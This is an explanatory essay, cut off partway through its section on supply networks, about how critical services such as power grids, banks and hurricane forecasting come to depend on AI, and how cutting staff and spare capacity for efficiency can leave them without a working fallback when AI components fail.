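# Resilience of critical services that depend on AI, and what efficiency costs them

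## What resilience means and how a service comes to depend on AI

A critical service, such as power, water, hospitals, payments or air traffic control, is one whose interruption endangers life, safety or the working of an economy. The organisations that run these services are giving AI a larger share of the daily work, from forecasting demand to proposing actions for staff to take. A service depends on AI if part of it would stop or get worse when an AI component disappeared or went wrong. Some dependency is harmless, and every service already relies on many things it could not easily replace. But safety researchers and regulators worry that the savings from AI may come from cutting the staff, skills and spare equipment that a service needs when something unplanned happens.

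### From advice to dependency

An electricity transmission operator keeps supply and demand on a high-voltage grid in balance from second to second. Its control room staff forecast the next day's demand, line up power stations to meet it, watch for overloaded lines and decide what to switch when equipment fails. The operator for most of Texas is ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that sharpens forecasts and gives staff recommendations in real time. The staff decide whether to act on those recommendations. If the system goes down on a quiet day, they make their own forecast and lose some accuracy. The US Department of Energy is funding more such tools through a programme called the Genesis Mission, as Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

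Next, AI does the routine work. Engineers are building agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulation runs and summarise the results, with human oversight to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a system called Grid-Agent detects voltage and overload problems, tries out a remedy in an isolated test environment, has a second agent check the result and can roll the change back before accepting it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes decision support for control rooms and cites half a dozen related assistants, including eGridGPT and GridMind. Once such a system works well, the operator's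 role can shrink to approving its output.

The rest of this example is hypothetical. After three good years, a finance director notices that two forecasters hardly ever change the AI's forecast, and that nobody opens an old forecasting program that still carries a licence fee. The director cuts the two posts and the licence. This saves money, and nothing gets worse on a normal day. But the control room has lost slack, meaning capacity, stock, time or staff beyond what normal operation needs.

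After a few more years, the people who used to forecast by hand have retired, the data feeds for the old program no longer exist, and the new recruits have only ever worked with the AI. Nobody decided that this should happen, but the control room now has no fallback, which means it cannot keep the service running, even at a lower level, when the AI component is lost.

Some regulators already see dependence on AI growing. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulators opened an audit of how gas, water and electric companies use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports their concern about new risks to critical infrastructure. A month later, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and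 why. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it is relevant to the hypothetical control room because staff who cannot work out what a system did would struggle to do the job without it.

### Four senses of resilience

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organisations cope with surprises. It developed in the early 2000s, partly in response to a series of NASA accidents. Conventional risk assessment lists the hazards people can think of and builds a defence against each, whereas resilience engineers ask what happens when a hazard was not on the list. Their definitions can be very broad. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required, which covers almost any good quality a system could have.

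In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, sorted the competing uses of "resilience" into four groups. Rebound is recovery after a shock, as when crews restore power lines after a storm. Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances the designers foresaw, for example by holding enough generation in reserve to survive losing the largest power station. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past the limits of its design. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through long cycles of change, which for a grid means decades of new loads, suppliers and staff.

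A change that makes a system more resilient in one sense can make it less resilient in another. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound. Similarly, an AI forecaster may perform better in every kind of weather it has already been used in but be harder to do without. Robustness concerns disturbances that the design allowed for, whereas resilience, in the sense that matters most for AI dependency, is the ability to keep a service going, or restore it, when something happens that the design did not foresee.

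The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed a system's limits. The Texas power grid failed this way in February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives a typical winter peak demand of 57 gigawatts, an extreme winter peak of 67, and an actual peak of 69. Demand two gigawatts above the extreme case need not overwhelm a grid, but the cold also knocked out power stations and gas supplies, and ERCOT had to cut off power to millions of people. *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a lecture abstract by Woods, cites both the Texas collapse and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia as examples of brittleness. AI was not to blame for either, but both show how performance can hold up well until a system reaches its limits and then collapse.

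The standard example of graceful extensibility is a hospital emergency department after a mass-casualty event. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes such a system as moving into a new way of working, with new resources, relationships and priorities. For example, doctors come from other wards and patients with minor injuries wait, so care is reduced but continues. This works only if the department still has some room for manoeuvre when the surprise arrives. Woods defines saturation as the point at which current demands have used up all of that room, and treats the risk of reaching it as the thing to measure.

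A long record of good service is little evidence of resilience, because a system can be both reliable and brittle, as Woods notes in the slides *Resilience is a Verb*. The slides list reasons organisations use to convince themselves not to prepare: breakdowns are rare, things have been improving, and when a response goes badly, it is because somebody broke the rules. People running a control room with an excellent AI system could sincerely give all of these reasons.

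The work of staff usually hides how brittle a system is. Woods argues that systems are more brittle than those in charge realise, but fail less often than they might because staff anticipate trouble and make up for the system's weaknesses. Managers under pressure to produce may not see that work, and so may accidentally cut the resources it depends on. That would explain why the two forecasters in the hypothetical control room looked idle.

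The evidence for the theory of graceful extensibility comes from case studies of failures and of successful improvisation. These make the mechanism believable but can't show how often it occurs. The theory is also hard to refute, because it implies that any system that survives a surprise had graceful extensibility and any system that collapses lacked it. Woods has been pointing out since 1987 that autonomous systems are brittle, and complains that people keep dismissing the problem because they expect the next advance in AI to remove it. He replies that resources are finite and the world keeps changing, so every system has a limit to what it can handle. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how much a given system can handle, and an AI system that copes with more surprises than the staff it replaced would leave the service better off.

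### Why efficiency tends to win

Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, called the pressure behind the cuts the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, quotes his simplest version, which is that people routinely choose between being efficient and being thorough because they can rarely be both at once. They sacrifice thoroughness when the demand for output is high, until they meet their output targets, and sacrifice efficiency when the demand for safety is high. In his slides, Hollnagel (2010) describes a choice between time to think and time to do. Too much thinking leaves no time to act, while too little means the action is badly prepared or wrong.

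People mostly make this trade-off through small, sensible shortcuts. Hounsgaard (2018) lists a dozen or so, including "It looks fine" and "It is normally OK, there is no need to check". Two others are assuming that somebody else will check the work later and assuming that somebody else has already checked it. Together, they can leave the work unchecked. In a control room with AI agents, the engineer who sets up the checking agent can rely on the operator to catch mistakes, while the operator relies on the checking agent.

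Hollnagel thought of the trade-off as something people make. In a passage from his book that mamund (2014) posted online, he writes that machines can make it only if their designers build it in, and that they then follow an algorithm where a person would use a rule of thumb. This distinction is less clear for agents built on language models, which can vary how much they check from one case to the next.

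A more serious gap between the principle and the fear about AI is that Hollnagel describes people with a limited amount of time, and AI changes that amount. If an agent can run a hundred simulations while an engineer sets up one, the control room can be both quicker and more thorough than before. The trade-off therefore does not prove that AI makes a service less resilient. The effect depends on what the organisation does with the hours it saves. It could use them for drills, preparing for unusual weather and checking the AI against an independent forecast, or it could cut staff. On Hollnagel's account, strong pressure for output favours cutting staff unless something counters it.

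### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators kept in a control room for emergencies might not be able to help when one occurs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

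Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level in a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Someone who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though lack of practice has left them with less.

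Watching an automated system is no easier. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. More fundamentally, if the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging those decisions and can at most check whether they look acceptable. AI makes this harder when nobody can reconstruct how it reached an answer, but may make it easier when it sets out its steps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes DrAgent, a tool that lays out its reasoning about a fault so that operators can inspect it.

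The paper's most important point over decades concerns the next generation of operators. Former manual operators were in charge of the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge feared that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. This differs from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had through lack of practice. Operators who have only ever worked beside the automatic system never learned the skill, so a refresher course will not restore it.

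The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. The paper calls this perhaps the final irony. Because these systems work so well, a budget-holder will see training for their failure as waste.

The argument has limits, some of which Bainbridge acknowledges. A process that can be shut down easily and inexpensively should shut down automatically. When a failure unfolds within seconds, no human can respond, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not exist. The ironies apply to processes that must keep running and that fail slowly enough for a person to make a difference, which include much of grid operation, hospital care and air traffic control. Bainbridge also assumed that the fallback was a human being. A second AI system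 might do instead, provided it does not fail along with the first.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on studies of process plants and cockpits from the 1970s and early 1980s. It contains no new measurements, but it has aged well. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) returned to it more than three decades later and found that the problems it described remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures and better design can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already described one such case, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Writing more procedures to deal with dependence on AI could create the same problem.

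### How an AI component fails a service

The simplest kind of failure is an outage, when the AI component stops responding because a data centre has gone down, a connection has broken or a supplier has withdrawn the product. Everyone notices, and the damage depends on how good the fallback is and how quickly staff can switch to it.

Silent degradation, in which a component keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, is harder to catch. Suppose the control room's forecasting model was trained on data from years when the region had few data centres, and then a dozen open nearby. A forecast still arrives every hour in the same format, but the errors grow. Operators cover the difference from reserves, and nobody mentions the errors until a cold evening when the reserves are already in use. Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting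 for its effects, which hides the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

That advice is compatible with graceful extensibility. Bainbridge objects to a machine whose performance declines so gradually that its supervisors don't notice, while Woods wants a service that can adapt when it reaches its limits. A control room can have both an AI component that fails obviously and people who can improvise once they know it has failed.

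A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly separate components at once, through an outage or silent degradation. It is dangerous because it undermines redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function. If a main system and its backup each fail on one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both are down together on one day in ten thousand. If just a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, that rises to about one day in a thousand. If all of them do, the backup provides no protection. An AI forecaster, the agent that checks it and the backup assistant may all run on the same model or in the same cloud. Such links are easy to overlook, and according to Woods's slides, hidden interdependencies multiply as a system's capabilities grow.

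A human fallback is independent of the AI on the day of a failure, because people can keep working when a data centre goes down. It becomes less independent over the years, because the better the AI works, the less practice those people get.

### What the evidence has to settle

Woods, Hollnagel and Bainbridge describe mechanisms by which efficiency could reduce resilience, but none of them measures the size of the effect. To find out whether efficiency gained from AI reduces resilience, and by how much, researchers have to compare how services cope with faults before and after they adopt AI, or take the AI away and see what happens. A service that ran slightly worse without its AI would be no cause for alarm, but if it ran worse than it did before adopting AI, that would suggest it had lost resilience.

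Most operators of critical services can produce a continuity plan. It is much less clear whether the plan's fallbacks would work at three in the morning with staff who have not forecast by hand for five years, or how many hours those staff could keep going.

The case for new frameworks depends on those answers. Banks, hospitals and power grids must already follow rules about backup and recovery, and people have proposed more rules for AI. These are worth adding only if dependence on AI causes failures that the existing rules don't cover. Silent degradation is the most likely such failure, because continuity rules tend to apply once something stops.

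## Surveys and official reviews of AI use in critical services

Some of the most detailed figures on AI in a critical service come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, have surveyed the industry four times. The Bank published the latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and 86% of them were using AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about AI agents.

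The 86% figure is a poor measure of dependency, because a bank that uses AI to tidy emails counts the same as one that uses it to decide which payments to block. Results also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI, compared with the Bank's figure of about 75%. Firm size probably explains part of the difference, since larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI.

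### What British firms buy in

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports earlier results, which Financial Reporter summarizes in *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses based on foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | – | 17% | 56% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
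| Highly material AI systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, usually runs on them, but the categories are not identical, so the rise from 17% to 56% is only a rough guide. The regulators also caution against comparing the years directly, because different firms replied and the survey's scope changed.

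Comparing systems within each year avoids some of that problem. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 35% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material and 33% of AI systems overall. By 2026 the gap had grown to 14 percentage points. Firms now seem to use outside suppliers more often for their most important AI systems than for the rest.

Only 24% of these firms said they had an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A supplier may change a model in a way that improves it for most customers but makes it worse at one bank's task, and a bank that relies on the supplier's assurances has little chance of noticing. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies,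 principles or standards, but only around half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

### Advice that a service can't do without

Four in five of the 105 firms had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Most used them to support human decisions. Just 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

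The 2% figure can make firms look more cautious than they are, because 46% already had agents that could act within rules set in advance. More importantly, it measures who makes the decision, not how dependent a firm is on the AI, which is a matter of what happens when the AI is unavailable. For example, losing a fully autonomous agent that books meeting rooms would cause little lasting disruption.

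AI that only advises can still be indispensable. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day. An AI model picks out the thousand most suspicious, and twenty analysts check fifty each and make every decision themselves. If the model fails, the analysts can still check a thousand payments, but they no longer know which thousand. The bank then has to choose between letting nearly everything through and stopping payments that are almost all legitimate. Its only realistic fallback is other software, such as an older set of fixed rules, if it has kept them up to date. In the 2024 survey, 64% of firms used AI for fraud detection or planned to.

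By contrast, staff in the previous section's control room could produce demand forecasts by hand because there were only a few to make, provided they still had the skill and the data. Training can preserve that kind of fallback, but it can't help much when the AI does more work than any affordable number of people could take over.

### Few suppliers, many customers

When many services rely on the same few suppliers, one failure can affect all those services. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, makes this argument in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Few banks can afford to build the most powerful models, so they rent them, and even a bank that builds its own may run it on a rented cloud. If customer-facing work relied heavily on such models, an outage of one or several could leave many firms unable to deliver vital services,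 including time-critical payments. The danger is greatest if firms can't switch suppliers quickly.

The Committee attached no probability to this scenario, but it shows why sensible decisions by each bank may not be enough. If ten banks each chose the most reliable supplier on the market, they could together create a risk of common-cause failure that none of them would see in its own risk assessment. Since 2024, UK regulators have had rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Committee thought some AI companies might eventually fall under them.

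The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, examined the AI supply chain in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, followed by cloud computing, which a few global companies dominate. The market for models also tends toward concentration. Some companies now operate in several layers, so a customer that changes its model may also have to change its cloud provider.

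The layers carry different risks for a running service. If chip deliveries stopped, a hospital's installed computers would keep working, and the shortage would affect the hospital later, when it needed to expand or replace them. An outage at a cloud company can stop a service within seconds. The FSB expects open-weight models, which organisations can download and run on their own equipment, to reduce reliance on particular suppliers. Operators still need staff who can run these models. The FSB also warns against using so many suppliers that nobody can manage them.

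In the 2026 UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That share is high, but because it counts relationships, it can overstate or understate how much firms depend on a single provider. A bank that splits its work between two of the three adds to the concentration figure even though it has some redundancy. Another bank may buy from two small AI companies without realising that both run on the same cloud.

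The FSB's most reassuring finding is that financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions, but the evidence was thin. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few respondents had asked firms how critical or material their AI applications were, and many found criticality hard to assess. The finding is also more than a year old, and British firms have since reported that a larger share of their most important AI systems comes from outside the firm.

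Officials have grown more worried over that time. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned about the risks of frontier AI in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". His immediate concern was cyberattacks, but a bank that loses its AI supplier needs a fallback whatever the cause. British MPs had meanwhile accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

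Economists have reached similar conclusions about the mechanism. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list lack of substitutability (users can't easily replace something or do without it) among the main sources of systemic financial risk. They argue that AI could amplify such risks through concentration, similar models, excessive trust and speed. Like the Committee's scenario, their argument is about what could happen.

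### Power, hospitals and transport

Outside finance, much of the evidence describes what AI does. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities using it to balance load and spot anomalies on the grid, and transport systems using it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn’t have to break things* gives examples ranging from dashboards for industrial control systems to managing electrical load in real time. In hospitals, AI can help diagnose disease.

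These uses differ greatly in how much would stop without them, which a list of uses doesn't show. If a dashboard fails, engineers can go back to the underlying readings. A system that adjusts electrical load in real time needs an automatic replacement, because people may be too slow to take over. A doctor can easily go a day without a diagnostic tool that gives a second opinion, but if a tool sets the order in which a radiologist sees several hundred scans, the department could come to rely on it to manage its workload.

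Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) spent a year studying AI in American infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, they conclude that operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards put in place now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

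Carnegie's paper describes AI as already becoming essential to managing the energy grid. That goes further than the Texas examples in the previous section, where AI only advises staff. Both descriptions could be accurate, since advice can become essential, but showing that it has would require evidence of what happens when the advice stops.

Pendleton and colleagues also contrast a bank, where a failed model might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cut off power and water. The Financial Policy Committee's payments scenario suggests that a failure at a bank could do more harm than this. Still, the evidence has a weakness, because the most detailed figures are for finance, where people can often get through a day's interruption, and a hospital or water company may have less time to restore service.

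AI and critical services also depend on each other. AI needs data centres, which need power and water, and it needs telecommunications to carry questions and answers. The grid, the water company and the telephone network are starting to rely on AI in turn. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites similar interdependence to argue that the US government should treat AI infrastructure as a critical sector of its own.

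Suppose a storm blacks out a region, and control room operators want their AI assistant to help plan the restoration. Even if the data centre is running on its generators, the operators can't reach the assistant if the telephone exchange between them and the data centre has exhausted its batteries. Engineers must first restore the exchange's power, which is one of the jobs the assistant was supposed to help with. A copy of the model on a computer in the control room, or staff who could plan the restoration themselves, would avoid this problem.

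Carnegie expects AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in, but most companies had not reported job cuts from it by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. This is some evidence that AI had not yet caused deep staff cuts in services, but the survey covers firms of all kinds, and a small average could hide the loss of a few people whose skills a control room can't replace.

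### Hurricane forecasting

AI can also make a critical service stronger. The US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasts help officials decide whom to evacuate and when, has used AI models since June 2025. It kept its other models, and its forecasters still write the official forecast. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AI model for tropical storms predicted tracks more accurately, on average, than a leading physics-based ensemble, a set of weather simulations run from slightly different starting points.

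When officials can trust a forecast earlier, other services have more time to prepare. Hospitals can move patients, and power companies can bring in repair crews before the roads flood. If the AI model failed during a storm, the centre could fall back on models that its forecasters already consult, so it should do about as well as it did before it adopted the AI model. Forecasters can also compare each forecast with the storm's actual track within days, so they could catch a model that was gradually getting worse much more easily than a bank could, since its loans take years to go bad.

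Keeping older models and human forecasters alongside the AI may become harder to defend as the AI improves. If an AI model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts for several seasons in a row, somebody would ask why the public should pay for older models and for forecasters whose changes seemed to make the forecast worse. Cutting them would save money and might even improve the average forecast, but the centre would lose what it would need if the AI failed on an unusual storm.

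### What a questionnaire can't find

Companies can report only the AI they know about. A hospital may buy scheduling software that contains no AI and later receive an AI feature in a routine update, without anyone deciding to adopt it. The supplier may rent its model from another company, which rents cloud computing from a third. In the UK survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI systems. The Financial Policy Committee noted that firms use AI as an input to many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the data regulators normally watch. Authorities also define AI differently, which makes their counts hard to combine.

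Better inventories would fix some of this. Operators could require suppliers to disclose which models their products use and to give notice before changing those models. Regulators could then identify which supposedly separate services share a model or a cloud provider.

An inventory would still not show whether the fallback works. A manager may tick "manual procedure in place" in good faith without ever having seen the procedure handle a full day's work. It would be more useful to ask when the organisation last ran the service without its AI component, for how long, and how much of the normal work it completed.

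## Mathematical models of efficiency and spare capacity

Unlike surveys of AI adoption, mathematical models offer several explanations for why careful managers would leave a service fragile. A modeller makes a few assumptions about hazards, costs and protection and works out exactly what follows from them, so the result applies to a real power grid only as far as the assumptions do. The models that matter most for AI dependency are about forests, factories and roads. Hardly any of them include AI, but they describe getting more output from the same equipment and staff, which is often why operators buy AI.

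In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems tuned for high output and protected against a known hazard. They found that such systems become efficient and robust to that hazard, but very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected events. They call this state highly optimized tolerance.

### A forest tuned to its sparks

The example is a forest on a square grid, 32 cells on each side, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from tree to neighbouring tree until the whole connected cluster has burned. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

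If a forester plants at random, the clusters are small while trees are few, and a fire does little damage, so each extra tree adds almost one tree to the yield. When about 59% of the cells on a large grid are full, the clusters join into one that stretches across the whole forest. Beyond that point, extra trees mostly add fuel, and the yield falls towards zero as the grid fills up.

In the planned version of the model, sparks fall mostly near one corner, and the forester knows the probability of a spark in every cell. Starting from an empty grid, the forester adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. Although nobody designs the layout in advance, this process produces compact blocks of trees separated by unbroken lines of empty cells that act as firebreaks. The blocks are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare. The yield rises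 above 0.9, whereas random planting never reaches 0.6.

The planned forest has two weaknesses that the random one lacks. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it into the next block, whereas one more tree in a random forest makes hardly any difference. The planned forest also depends on sparks landing where the forester expected. If they start to land evenly across the grid, they hit the huge blocks in areas where sparks used to be rare, and large fires become more likely than small ones. A random forest loses the same amount on average wherever the sparks fall.

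Carlson and Doyle write that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", but they see the same pattern in electric power networks, where dense connections and protective relays cope with most disturbances but a small initial fault can still cause a blackout costing billions. A grid operator who used AI to hold only the reserve each hour's forecast required would be in a similar position to the forester. The operator would hold a large reserve in the hours that were risky in past data and a small one in the others, which would work well as long as the same hours remained risky.

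### Two hazards and one budget

A smaller example lets us quantify the danger. An operator divides one unit of protection between two hazards, so r₁ + r₂ = 1. The loss is 1/r₁ if hazard 1 strikes and 1/r₂ if hazard 2 strikes. Exactly one will strike, and the operator believes the probability is 0.9 for hazard 1 and 0.1 for hazard 2. The operator's expected loss is therefore 0.9/r₁ + 0.1/r₂.

At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to the other does not change the expected loss. This happens when 0.9/r₁² equals 0.1/r₂², so protection should be proportional to the square root of each hazard's probability. The square root of 0.9 is three times the square root of 0.1, so hazard 1 gets 0.75 and hazard 2 gets 0.25. The table compares this design with an equal split and a split between the two.

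| Protection against hazards 1 and 2 | Expected loss if the probabilities are right | Expected loss if they are reversed | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 1.65 | 2.85 | 3 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

Tuning reduces losses by 0.4 when the operator is right about the probabilities and increases them by 1.73 when the operator has them backwards. The tuned design beats the equal split as long as the true probability of hazard 1 is above 0.75, so the operator's estimate can be off by a fair amount. An operator who saw a 15% chance of having the two probabilities reversed would still do better, on average, to tune.

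A hazard that isn't on the list causes more serious trouble. An operator who thought hazard 2 impossible would provide no protection against it, and the formula would then give an infinite loss. Real losses are finite, but an efficient design tends to remove protection against whatever its designers consider impossible. Resilience, in the sense of the ability to cope with what the designers did not foresee, depends on that protection.

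### Giving up a little yield to avoid ruin

The forester in Carlson and Doyle's model cares only about average yield. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argued in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that a sensible forester would also care about the worst case, and that doing so changes the design.

They first solved a version of the forest model exactly, treating the forest as a continuous area divided into patches, with a penalty proportional to the length of the firebreaks. In the layout with the highest average yield, a place where sparks are eight times as likely has patches a quarter of the size. The biggest patches are therefore where sparks are least likely, so fires there are rare but do the most damage. Such a fire can happen even if every firebreak holds and the spark pattern stays the same, because the layout that maximizes average yield includes these large patches.

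Newman and his colleagues then changed the forester's goal to maximising an average score. The score for each outcome is (1 − s)^α/α, a formula from economics, where s is the share of the forest that burns. When α is 1, this goal is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values of α give large losses extra weight, and when α is below zero, losing the entire forest counts as infinitely bad.

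On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the yield-maximising design kept 0.904 of the forest on average, while risk-averse designs kept 0.900 with α at −3 and 0.888 with α at −5. The risk-averse designs gave up between half a percent and two percent of the yield, but they made very large fires much rarer and eliminated the possibility of losing everything.

The two-hazard example suggests why this insurance can add so little to the expected loss. Near the best split, the expected loss barely changes as protection shifts from one hazard to the other. Moving from 0.75 and 0.25 to two-thirds and one-third raises the expected loss by only 0.05 but cuts the largest possible loss from 4 to 3.

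This kind of fragility comes from the goal, not from optimisation itself. The same AI system would produce one water network if an operator asked it to minimise average running cost, and a different one if the operator also required that no district ever lose more than a few hours' supply.

This reply has limits. Newman and colleagues only conjectured that risk-averse designs would also hold up better against gaps in firebreaks and changed spark patterns. They had good reason, because smaller patches limit the damage from a spark anywhere, but that would not help against something outside the model, such as a wind that carries fire across every firebreak. They also noted that risk aversion could reduce yield more in other models. Nor does either design closely resemble real forests. In the yield-maximising model, fires above a given size become about thirty times rarer when that size is raised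 tenfold, but in records of real fires they become only about three times rarer. The argument shows that a system can in principle be protected against large losses with little loss of efficiency, but an operator would still have to find out how much efficiency a particular service would lose.

### Who pays when the slack has gone

Even an operator that fears ruin may cut too much spare capacity if other people bear most of the losses from a failure. Suppose a water company pays 5 million a year for a crew that can run its treatment works by hand. Without the crew, there is a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs the company 100 million and everyone else 400 million through business closures, illness and bottled water. Assume the crew would prevent all of this damage.

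The crew costs the company 5 million a year and saves it an expected 2 million (2% of 100 million), so dismissing the crew leaves the company 3 million a year better off. But the expected loss to society as a whole is 10 million a year, twice what dismissing the crew saves. The managers' sums are correct but leave out the costs that they don't have to pay.

With these figures, the company would keep the crew only if the yearly chance of failure were above 5%, while society would want the crew at anything above 1%. Private and public interests conflict between these two thresholds, where failures are fairly rare and very costly. A regulator could close the gap by making the company pay at least 150 million of other people's losses, which would raise its own expected loss to the cost of the crew. This works only if the company could pay that much, because a firm that would go bankrupt first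 has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it can pay.

The cut will usually seem to have been the right decision. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the company has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and most chief executives stay for less time than that.

AI can change this calculation even when it works perfectly. Suppose that before the company adopted AI, the crew ran the plant every day, and that this work was worth 4 million a year. Keeping people who could cope in an emergency then effectively cost only 1 million, less than the 2 million the company expected to save by it, so the company kept them without thinking of them as slack. Once AI does the daily work, the same crew costs the full 5 million and has nothing to do on most days. The expected saving is still 2 million, because neither the hazard nor the crew's value in a crisis has changed. Someone now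 has to pay separately for a fallback that used to be a by-product of ordinary work.

### Supply networks near a precipice

The water company's choice harms its customers, but it doesn't change what other companies do. In a supply network, all the firms are making such choices at once. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models firms that need several made-to-order inputs and have several possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with a certain probability, which the firm can raise by spending money, for example on closer contact with the supplier. A firm can produce only if, for each input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. The same condition applies to its suppliers and to their suppliers, down to firms that buy standard goods on the open market.

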